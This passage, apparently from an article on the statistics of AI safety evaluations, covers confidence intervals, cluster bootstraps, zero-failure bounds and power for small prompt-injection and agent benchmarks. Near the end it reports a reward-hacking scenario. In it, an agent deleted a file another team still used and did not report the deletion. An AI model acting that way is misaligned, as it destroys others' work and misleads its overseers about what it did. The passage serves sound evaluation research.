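where n is the number of independent test cases. To be 95% sure that the scores of ten filters are all within 10 points of the truth, this formula asks for 300 independent tasks. It is a cautious bound, but no refinement of it will make six tasks enough for repeated use.

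### What happened to well-used test sets

Large test sets have lasted better than the theory suggested. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

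The ranking of the models barely changed on the new test sets, and overfitting to the old ones seems not to explain the drop in scores. If years of reuse had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so better models lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A team that rewrites a safety benchmark should expect the same problem, since even a careful copy can give quite different success rates.

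Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout a competition, while a private part decides the final ranking, so any overfitting should appear as a gap between the two scores. In the competitions scored on accuracy, the gap was typically below one percentage point, even for the top submissions.

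The exceptions are more relevant to safety benchmarks. One competition's test set had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In another, the public test set had 90 examples. In a third, the public and private parts were not comparable random samples. A safety benchmark with 360 test rows from six errands resembles these competitions more than it resembles ImageNet, where researchers usually test on 50,000 images.

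One reason for the good results is that the models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the winner's excess by more than a third.

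*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the Kaggle and ImageNet results as deeply surprising. The results are reassuring about large test sets and human researchers who see one score at a time, but less so about an automated search that reads the full transcript of every failure, because a transcript contains far more information about a task than a score does.

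*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests preparing several test sets in advance. After each round of a competition, the organisers turn the old test set into a development set and open a new one. A safety benchmark would need more tasks to do this, because dividing six test errands into three sets of two would leave each set nearly useless.

### Test sets that developers never see

Another approach is to *sequester* the test set, or keep it on the evaluator's own computers. Developers submit a model and get back scores, but not the tasks. NIST launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations can contribute unpublished datasets, and developers can volunteer models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the results on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

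The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, models in the first three tests interpret measurements of quantum dots (641 trials), images of genetic variants (10,000 trials) and pictures of public safety events (3,000 trials). None tests whether a model behaves harmfully, but the method would suit prompt-injection tasks just as well. The trial counts are like row counts, so readers would also need to know how many devices, genomes or scenes the trials come from. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme has few datasets so far.

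Sequestering test tasks makes them much less likely to end up in a model's training data. It doesn't stop adaptive reuse if developers can submit as often as they like, so the evaluator also has to limit submissions or apply a rule like the Ladder. It also doesn't remove the winner's curse. If 50 developers each submit one model and the evaluator announces the best, the winning score is still partly luck, even though none of the developers has seen the tasks. The evaluator can apply a correction like the one in *SOTA or Luck?*, or rerun the top few models on new tasks.

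### What no split repairs

Even a perfect split can't make the test tasks more varied than the benchmark they come from. If one author wrote all 30 errands, that author's habits will appear in both the development and test errands. Perhaps every planted instruction begins with an urgent request, or every attacker wants money. A filter may learn those habits from the development errands and pass the test without having seen the test errands. Evaluators can hold out a template, but they can't hold out the benchmark's only author, so the developer needs errands from another team.

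Once a benchmark is public, its test tasks can also enter the next model's training data through web pages, papers and copies of the code. The model may then refuse those particular requests but comply with similar ones, which makes it look safer than it is. A split between development and test tasks can't reveal this, because the model has seen both. Evaluators can test for it by checking whether the model does worse on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

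Selection can also happen after the test. Suppose 20 teams each test one defence properly on their own held-out tasks, and only the three with good results publish. Every published figure comes from a clean test set, but together the figures make defences look better than they are. Publishing the plan and the number of candidates beforehand would help, and so would reporting the failures.

Finally, attackers can adapt once a defence is public. The test set measures the defence against attacks that existed when the evaluators ran it, but attackers who study the defence will write different ones. Li and colleagues tried to anticipate this by keeping their harnesses for Agent-SafetyBench fixed while an automated attacker revised its requests up to 16 times per task. The attacks succeeded on fewer than 18% of tasks, but people with months to study the published harness may do better than one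 automated attacker with 16 tries.

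## Confidence intervals when the tasks are few or no failure is seen

A clean split removes the bias that comes from picking a winner, but it leaves the running example with only six test tasks. The usual 95% interval, the estimate ±1.96 standard errors, assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption when there are many independent results, but six may be too few.

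Suppose attacks succeed in 60%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% of one model's rows on the six test errands, an average of 20%. Treating each errand's rate as one observation gives a standard error of 9.3 points and an interval from 1.8% to 38.2%.

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the standard error is known. Here evaluators have to estimate it from six rates, and if the six errands happen to have similar rates, the estimate will be too small. Even if errands' success rates were normally distributed, an interval calculated this way from six errands would contain the true average only about 89% of the time.

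Attack success rates usually aren't normally distributed across tasks. Often most tasks have low rates and a few have very high ones. If a small benchmark happens to miss the vulnerable tasks, its average and standard error are both too low, so the confidence interval is too narrow around a misleading score.

### Simulated benchmarks with known answers

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly the usual interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), does on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), 80,000 in all. They then calculated each kind of interval's *coverage*, the share of benchmarks for which it contained the true rate.

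With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5%. An exact calculation for the same set-up shows how quickly coverage falls on smaller benchmarks:

| Questions | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 68% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% (simulated) |

With three questions and true rates spread evenly, the four possible results (0, 1, 2 or 3 successes) are equally likely. For two of these results, 0 and 3 successes, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and can't contain the true rate.

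The lower end of the interval also falls below 0% whenever the observed rate is less than 1/(1 + n/1.96²), which is about 11% with 30 questions and 39% with six. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real data from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. The formula does worst at rates near zero, which are the rates safety evaluators hope to see.

### Better intervals for yes/no results

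Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed rate p̂, in the sense that

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here depends on the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂, so it isn't zero when p̂ is zero. Solving for p gives limits that always lie between 0% and 100%.

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes in n questions, the updated distribution of the rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

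A third option, the exact or *Clopper–Pearson* interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. Its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the other two.

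The table compares the methods when an attack always works on some errands and never on the rest, so that each errand amounts to one yes/no result:

| Method | Works on 1 of 6 errands | Works on 6 of 30 errands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual formula | −13.2% to 46.5% | 5.7% to 34.3% |
| Wilson | 3.0% to 56.4% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| Bayesian | 3.7% to 57.9% | 9.6% to 37.5% |
| Exact | 0.4% to 64.1% | 7.7% to 38.6% |

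With 30 errands, the whole interval mainly shifts up by about three points. With six errands, the upper limit, which is the limit that matters for an attack success rate, rises by ten points or more.

The Bayesian interval's starting assumption may be wrong. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing the true rates from narrower ranges, including one centred on about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but this error shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. An evaluator who wants to avoid overstating safety can accept intervals that are too wide.

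### Small benchmarks with many rows per task

None of these formulas can be applied directly to the 360 test rows, because rows from the same task are correlated. For such data Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with two unknowns, the average success rate θ and a number d that determines how much tasks differ. Each task t has its own success rate, drawn from

θ(t) ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

and each row of that task succeeds with probability θ(t). In this model the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so a small d means that tasks differ a lot.

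The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions and calculates, for each pair, the probability of the observed number of successes on every task. It then draws again from these pairs, with more weight on those that fit the results better, and takes the middle 95% of the θ values. This takes a fraction of a second.

In simulations with clustered questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every benchmark size. On small benchmarks, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true value too rarely because they still use the 1.96 multiplier.

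The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the data were simulated from that model. The coverage of its intervals stayed close to the target when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the average rate, but they don't appear to have varied the distribution of d. That distribution gives ρ only about a 10% chance of being below 0.3. If a benchmark has only six tasks and they are fairly similar, this assumption could widen the interval considerably, so evaluators should try other distributions for d and report how much its limits change.

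### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap over whole tasks, also called a *cluster bootstrap*, needs no assumption about how success rates are distributed. For the six test errands, the steps are:

1. Draw six errands at random with replacement, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 60 rows of each errand drawn, and include them twice if the errand came up twice.
3. Recompute the attack success rate from these rows.
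4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

One draw might include the errand with a 60% success rate twice and leave out the one with 30%, which gives an average of 25%. Over all 46,656 possible draws, the middle 95% of averages runs from 5% to 38%.

This interval is much wider than the 16% to 24% that comes from treating the 360 rows as independent, but it is still too narrow because there are few tasks. With G tasks, the spread of the bootstrap averages is √((G − 1)/G) times what it should be, which makes it 9% too small with six tasks and 5% too small with ten. The percentile method also doesn't account for the fact that six tasks give only a rough estimate of the spread.

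A more serious problem is that the bootstrap can redraw only tasks already in the benchmark. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 16 model configurations on 15 tasks that measure capability, not safety. They ran each task five times under each of three conditions, for 3,600 attempts in total. The best configuration passed 14 tasks on all five attempts and the remaining task on four. Its score was 98.7%, with a bootstrap interval from 96.0% to 100%.

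About a third of the draws omit the one imperfect task and give a score of exactly 100%. No draw can contain a task that the model always fails, because the benchmark has none. But if the 15 tasks were a random sample, up to 18% of similar tasks could be ones it always fails, by the method for zero failures explained below. García-Carrasco and colleagues call their intervals approximate and treat them as descriptions of this set of tasks.

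Cui and colleagues give a similar warning about the bootstrap intervals for their robotics benchmark, which has ten tasks in each of four suites. They point out that nobody has established the coverage of such intervals with ten clusters per suite, and that the literature gives no number of clusters that is always enough.

### Corrections for few tasks

The simplest correction is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the *t-distribution*, which has wider tails than the normal distribution to allow for an estimated standard error. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which for G tasks is G − 1:

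| Tasks | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Wider than ±1.96 by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5 | 2.57 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | 15% |
| 15 | 14 | 2.14 | 9% |
| 30 | 29 | 2.05 | 4% |

García-Carrasco and colleagues used this correction, with 14 degrees of freedom for their 15 tasks, when they estimated how much tools and other conditions helped. Every effect that differed clearly from zero under the normal distribution still did with the correction.

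For the six errands, the t-interval runs from −4% to 44%. It allows for uncertainty in the standard error but still assumes that errors are symmetric around the average, so it includes impossible values below zero. When Bowyer and colleagues used t-intervals for the difference between two models, coverage improved, but the intervals were more than 100 points wide on the smallest benchmarks.

The *wild cluster bootstrap*, which the economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller set out in 2008, flips signs instead of redrawing tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a true average of 50% is compatible with the six errands' results:

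1. Subtract 50% from the result of every row.
2. Toss a coin for each errand. On heads, keep the differences for all its rows, and on tails, reverse their signs.
3. Divide the average of the resulting differences by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat for many sets of tosses, or for every possible set.
5. Compare these ratios with the ratio from the real data. If fewer than 5% of them are at least as far from zero, 50% lies outside the interval.

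The interval contains every value that this test does not reject. The method takes its cut-off from the data, whereas the t-interval uses a standard curve, but it needs at least six tasks to reject any value at the 5% level. Six tasks have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign leaves the size of the ratio unchanged, so the smallest possible share is 2 in 64, or 3.1%. With five tasks it is 2 in 32, or 6.25%. Cui and colleagues went through all 1,024 patterns for ten tasks in a related sign-flip test for differences between models.

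Here are the results of each method for the same six errands, with an average of 20%:

| Method | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 360 rows treated as independent | 16% to 24% |
| Six errands, ±1.96 standard errors | 2% to 38% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 5% to 38% |
| Six errands, t-distribution | −4% to 44% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, all 64 patterns | 0% to 60% |

The last interval is so wide partly because a test with only 64 patterns is coarse. But the first interval implies that the rate is almost certainly below 25%, and six errands are too few to support that.

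### Ten families behind 80 tasks

A comparison can change from clear to doubtful when evaluators resample task families instead of individual tasks. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested agents that answer business questions from a database. This is not a safety test, but about half the questions require the agent to ask for clarification, abstain or refuse. Lee's agent, a small model with a layer of fixed rules, responded correctly to 53.7% of 80 test tasks, compared with 30.0% for a larger model without those rules.

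Lee had committed in advance to bootstrapping over tasks and to writing that one system "outperforms" another only if the interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference was +0.237, with an interval from +0.112 to +0.375. But the 80 tasks came from 10 template families, and when Lee resampled families instead, the interval widened to −0.125 to +0.562, which includes zero. In a second comparison, with a small model that had worked examples in its prompt, resampling families widened the interval from +0.137 to +0.400 to −0.075 to +0.575, which also includes zero.

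The first interval became 2.6 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 7, so the 80 tasks were equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The breakdown by question type suggests that the interval widened because results like these depend heavily on which families the benchmark contains. Both systems answered half of the 32 standard questions correctly. The rule-based agent's entire lead of 19 tasks came from three other types: eight questions about renamed or retired columns, seven that the database couldn't answer and four ambiguous ones. All 16 ambiguous questions in the test came from two templates.

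Lee kept the word "outperforms" because the advance commitment was meant to prevent changes to the method after seeing the results. Lee also warns that a bootstrap over 10 clusters is "an unreliable interval estimator in its own right", so he treats the wider interval as evidence that the first one is too narrow, not as a replacement for it. Lee concludes that the data support the direction of the effect but not its size. However, the family-level interval includes zero and is probably too narrow itself, so even the direction is less certain than Lee suggests.

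### When no failure is seen

The strongest result a safety test can produce is no failures. In that case, the usual formula and the cluster bootstrap both give a useless confidence interval of zero width, because a set of zeros has no variance and every resample of it is also all zeros.

This happened in the housing-scam benchmark of Xu and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in all 60 cases of one type of scam, in which the contact offers too little evidence to justify the next step. The rate at which it let the user carry on was therefore zero, and a bootstrap over scenario families gave an interval from 0% to 0%. That interval does not show that the model would never miss such a scam.

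An exact bound is easy to derive. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model fails none of n independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is close to 3/n if n is large. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

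| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39.3% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 360 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate lies above it. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on that side, which raises the upper limit for six trials with no failures from 39% to 46%. Papers should state which they use.

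### Two bounds from one clean test

Suppose a model in the running example has no failures on the test set. An evaluator could take n to be the 360 rows and report a failure rate of at most 0.8%, or the six tasks and report at most 39%. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies to more rows from the same six tasks, and the second applies to new tasks of the same kind.

The row figure supports the claim that if someone ran these six errands again with the same attacks and conditions, the average failure rate per row would be at most 0.8%. This holds even if some errands are riskier than others, because unequal failure rates make a result with no failures less likely than equal rates with the same average.

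The task figure applies to other errands of the same sort if the six resemble a random sample of them. It is an upper bound on the share of errands on which the model would fail at least once in 60 rows. Testing all 30 errands without a failure would lower it to 9.5%. It doesn't estimate the failure rate per row. If 39% of errands were vulnerable, the average rate per row would be about 2% if attacks succeeded in 5% of the rows on each vulnerable errand, and 39% if they always succeeded there.

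Running each errand twice as often without a failure would halve the row bound to 0.4% but leave the task bound at 39%.

Evaluators who want a bound on the average failure rate per row for new errands have to assume something about how errands differ. In Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model, the chance that all m rows of a task are free of failures is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

(d(1 − θ) + j) / (d + j)

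Setting ρ to 0.3 and looking for the θ at which a clean test has a 5% chance gives a bound between the other two:

| Clean test | Row bound, these tasks only | Row bound, similar tasks (ρ = 0.3) | Bound on share of similar tasks with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 tasks, 360 rows | 0.8% | 6.0% | 39% |
| 30 tasks, 1,800 rows | 0.17% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The figures in the middle column depend on the assumed ρ and on the shape of the beta distribution, and we can't check either one from a test with no failures. The other two columns don't require these assumptions.

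The same arithmetic applies to published results with no failures. Xu and colleagues' 60 cases are 20 families, each worded in three styles. The upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9% if all 60 cases are independent, and 13.9% if only the 20 families are. Lee reports that none of the agents tried to run a prohibited command on eight adversarial questions, and writes that the safety property holds. For an agent that relies on the model's own judgement, eight questions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% on similar questions. Lee is more careful about the fixed rules' checks, which wrongly rejected none of 140 correct database queries, and calls this "not a proof of soundness". The upper bound on the rate of wrong rejections is 2.1%, or higher if the queries came from a smaller number of templates.

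To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 10% of tasks, evaluators need 29 independent tasks without a failure. They need 59 such tasks for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. With 30 tasks, one failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to 14.9%.

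## Comparing models and defences, and how many tasks that takes

Developers often care more about the difference between two scores than about either score, for example when they want to know whether a filter stops more attacks than a warning in the system prompt. If they test both defences on the same tasks, they can measure the difference more precisely than either score.

Write aᵢ for the attack success rate on task i with the warning, bᵢ for the rate with the filter, and dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ for the difference. The average of the dᵢ equals the difference between the two scores, and its variance over n tasks is

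variance of the difference = (σ²a + σ²b − 2rσaσb)/n

Here σa and σb are the standard deviations of the task rates under each defence, and r is the correlation between the two lists of rates. If both standard deviations equal σ, this simplifies to

SE(paired) = (σ/√n) × √(2(1 − r))

The first factor is the standard error of a single score. The standard error of the difference is 1.41 times as large at r = 0, the same size at r = 0.5, and less than half as large at r = 0.9. Testing the defences on separate sets of errands makes r zero. On shared errands r is usually positive, because an errand that is easy to attack when the warning is used tends to be easy to attack when the filter is used too.

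### Six errands and two defences

In the running example, each defence has 20 rows per errand for each model (5 attacks × 4 repeats). Suppose one model gives these results on the six test errands:

| Errand | Warning | Filter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 6 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 10 |
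| Standard error | 9.9 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The two columns of rates have a correlation of 0.87, so the standard error of the difference is only 5.0 points. With two separate sets of six errands, it would have been √(9.9² + 8.0²), or 12.7 points.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap, a common way to compare two scores, is a poor test of the difference here. The intervals overlap almost completely, but each one includes the variation in difficulty that the subtraction removes. Even so, six errands are too few to establish a difference. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57, so the margin around the 10-point difference is ±12.9 points and the interval includes zero.

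When tasks come in families, evaluators can apply the clustered standard error to the differences. They match each filter row with a warning row for the same errand and attack, subtract, and add up the deviations within each cluster c:

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

Here n is the number of matched pairs and d̄ is the average difference. Squaring each cluster's sum includes every pair of differences within that cluster, as in Miller's formula for a single score.

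Suppose errands 1 and 3 share one mailbox, errands 2 and 4 share another, and errands 5 and 6 share a third. The filter's average benefits in these mailboxes are 25, 0 and 5 points. The formula gives a standard error of 6.2 points, which is too low with only three clusters. Treating the mailbox averages as three observations gives 7.6 points, and the multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 4.30, so the margin grows to ±33 points. The filter seems to work well in one mailbox, but three mailboxes are too few to show how common such mailboxes are.

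### Statistical power

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size (that is, the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero). Researchers usually aim for 80%.

An estimate counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It also varies around the true difference, and 80% of the time it lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference, written Δ, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The standard error is σd/√n, where σd is the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, so

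n = 7.85 × σd²/Δ²

Evaluators have to supply σd, either from earlier results or from assumptions. For the running example, assume that:

- attacks succeed about 20% of the time, averaged over the two defences
- ρ is 0.3, so the variance of the tasks' true rates is 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 and the run-to-run variance is 0.112
- the true rates under the two defences have a correlation of 0.7
- each defence has 20 rows per task, which behave like plain repeats.

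The true differences then have a variance of 2 × 0.048 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.0288. Run-to-run noise from both defences adds 2 × 0.112/20 = 0.0112. The total is 0.04, so σd is 20 points.

| True difference | Tasks if both defences share them | Tasks if each defence has its own set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 128 | about 680 |
| 10 points | 34 | about 170 |
| 20 points | 10 | about 45 |

(The formula gives 126, 32 and 8 for shared tasks. The t-distribution adds about two to each.)

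Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Under the same assumptions, a comparison would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 11 points with all 30 errands, or about 29 points with the six test errands. With six errands, even a perfect filter might not show a statistically significant benefit. In the earlier six-errand example, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average. If a filter stopped them all, its benefit would have the same t-interval as that average, from −4 to 44 points, which includes zero.

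Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. If the filter's true benefit is 10 points and σd is 20, a result from six errands is significant only when the measured benefit exceeds about 21 points, so any significant benefit would be at least twice the real one. This is another form of the winner's curse, and it can happen even when the developer tests a single filter.

### How far repeats can replace tasks

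Repeats shrink only the run-to-run part of the variance. With K rows per task under each defence,

σd² = 0.0288 + 0.224/K

The table shows how many shared tasks the evaluators then need for a 10-point difference:

| Rows per task and defence | Tasks needed | Total rows, both defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 201 | 402 |
| 4 | 69 | 552 |
| 20 | 34 | 1,360 |
| 100 | 27 | 5,400 |
| unlimited | 25 | – |

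The first few repeats help a lot here, because a single yes/no result is a very noisy measure of a task's success rate. Going from 1 row per task to 4 reduces the number of tasks needed by 132, while going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only 7 and adds about 4,000 rows. No number of repeats makes 24 tasks enough. When tasks are easy to produce and runs are not, it is better to use many tasks with one run each. Safety benchmark tasks usually take more work to write than to run, so a handful of repeats is probably a good compromise.

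### Planning from earlier results

These calculations depend on guesses about ρ. Qiu's study of benchmark sources, cited earlier for its measurements of ρ, also tested whether evaluators can replace the guess with data from a pilot or from earlier systems. Qiu fixed the number of problems, varied how many sources they came from, and predicted how much the standard deviation of the score would grow. In its simplest form, the formula is

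variance = (1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − V/N) × W/(tV)

where the evaluators use t of the T available sources and V of the N problems in each. B is the variance between sources, and W is the variance between problems from the same source. The factors in brackets allow for a limited supply, as in Abadie and colleagues' formula.

For the school mathematics problems of GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the variances from the templates of 15 original questions and tested the predictions on the templates of 85 others. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates rather than from 100 templates multiplied the standard deviation by 3.52. The formula had predicted 3.49, although it was off by as much as 16% on single splits of the data. The textbook design effect, which assumes an unlimited supply of templates, predicted only 2.77. This was too low because the 100-template sample used up many of the available templates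 (30 of the 40 hardest, for example), which made that sample unusually precise.

On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot cost nothing. Qiu took the public results of 10 randomly chosen systems and predicted the precision of 40-task samples for 119 others:

| How the 40 tasks are chosen | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 from each of 8 projects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 from each of 4 projects | 1.13 | 1.10 |
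| 20 from each of 2 projects | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 40 from 1 project | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Each ratio compares the standard deviation with that of 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500. Sampling from eight projects gave a slightly lower standard deviation than a random draw because only ten projects have at least five tasks, so a sample from eight covers nearly all the eligible projects in equal shares. Adjusting the scores for task difficulty helped more than any of these choices, lowering the standard deviation from 7.1 points to about 5.5, the same as a random draw of about 67 tasks.

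An estimate of ρ from outside the benchmark is most useful when the benchmark has very few sources. With tasks from two projects, a bootstrap over projects gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project, the intervals never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. When Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, calculated with ρ from the pilot systems, coverage rose to 94–95%. A safety evaluator with six mailboxes could do the same if someone had published row-level results for an earlier benchmark with many mailboxes.

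The prediction is for a typical system, so a new system may need a wider interval than the plan assumed. For samples from two projects, the middle half of systems had measured ratios from 1.13 to 1.37. The method also did worse when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts worked. The widened intervals then had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Many jailbreak scores follow the same any-success rule, so the correction may not work for them.

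### Stopping a benchmark early

Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators may be tempted to stop once one agent is clearly ahead. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed finished public leaderboards to test how soon evaluators could safely stop. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the tasks in many different orders and checked whether the partial results supported the same conclusion as the complete benchmark.

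At each stage, the rule could conclude that agent A beats agent B by more than a chosen threshold, conclude that it doesn't, or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang called a share of the tasks sufficient if it met four targets:

1. When B wins or the lead is too small on the full benchmark, the rule wrongly favours A at most 5% of the time.
2. When A wins by enough, the rule wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.
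3. The rule draws a conclusion before seeing a representative mix of tasks at most 5% of the time.
4. At most 25% of comparisons remain unresolved.

The fourth target matters because unresolved comparisons don't count as errors. A rule that never reached a conclusion would make no mistakes at all.

For the third, Huang required each group of tasks to appear roughly in proportion to its size. For example, after 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, at least eight must have come from a project that has 44 tasks in the full set. Otherwise A might look better only because the first tasks came from a project it does well on.

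With a threshold of zero, so that any lead counts, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate apps by writing code. On tau-bench, which tests customer service agents, 25% were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, or 450 tasks. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the rule missed the targets even with 95% of the tasks, because it left too many comparisons unresolved, though it made few errors.

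Lite needed so many tasks partly because it required a strict mix of tasks across projects. When Huang let every project fall one task short of its quota, 75% of the tasks were enough. Lite also needed fewer tasks when A had to lead by 5 or 10 points, because a one-task lead no longer decided the answer. A percentage such as 15% is therefore a poor rule for other benchmarks, and an evaluator who stops early needs to set the threshold and the required mix of tasks in advance.

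Huang's target was the result on the full benchmark, which the study tried to predict from partial runs. If one agent leads another by a single task out of 500, a partial run that correctly predicts this lead has met the target, but the lead is almost no evidence that the agent would do better on new tasks. The power formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference that would hold on new tasks, and for agents with similar scores, that number can be larger than the benchmark.

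### Gaps on the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from an AI security company, has a recent example of both large and small gaps. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent games the check on its work instead of doing the job, or takes a harmful shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

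Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This wording implies that the scenarios count equally, so each can contribute at most 4 points. Dividing a score by 4 and rounding up gives the smallest number of scenarios that could have produced it, and the same works for a gap between two models:

| Model | Cheating rate | Fewest scenarios behind the rate | Fewest behind the gap from GPT-6.2 Astra |
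| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 | 16 |

The gap of 3.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario. In that case its standard error would also be 3.3 points. More generally, if two models differ by the same amount on k of the 25 scenarios and not at all on the rest, the difference divided by its standard error is

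√(24k/(25 − k))

The size of the difference cancels out of the ratio, which is 1 for one scenario, 1.44 for two and 2.14 for four. With 24 degrees of freedom, the ratio has to exceed 2.06 for the gap to be significant, so a gap that comes from fewer than four scenarios can't be significant, however large it is on each.

Grok 4.7's cheating rate was 50 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Because Astra hardly ever cheated, the margin on that gap is at most about ±21 points, even if Grok cheated every time in about half the scenarios and never in the others. One or two scenarios therefore can't account for the difference.

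The number of runs is less clear. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of 0.8% and 8.0% are, but 4.1% and 50.9% aren't, so at least some scenarios probably have several variants.

Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2. The interval's width corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the interval allows for differences between scenarios, Opus's cheating can't all be in one or two of them, because the interval would then be much wider. A model that cheats 20% of the time in five scenarios and never in the other 20 would have an interval about this wide. If the interval allows only for run-to-run noise, it would have to be wider to cover new scenarios.

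If Fable's results are spread out in the same way, its gap from GPT-6.2 Astra is just short of significant, and detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take a little over 50 scenarios, according to the power formula. If the gap comes from one scenario in 25, it would take about 200.

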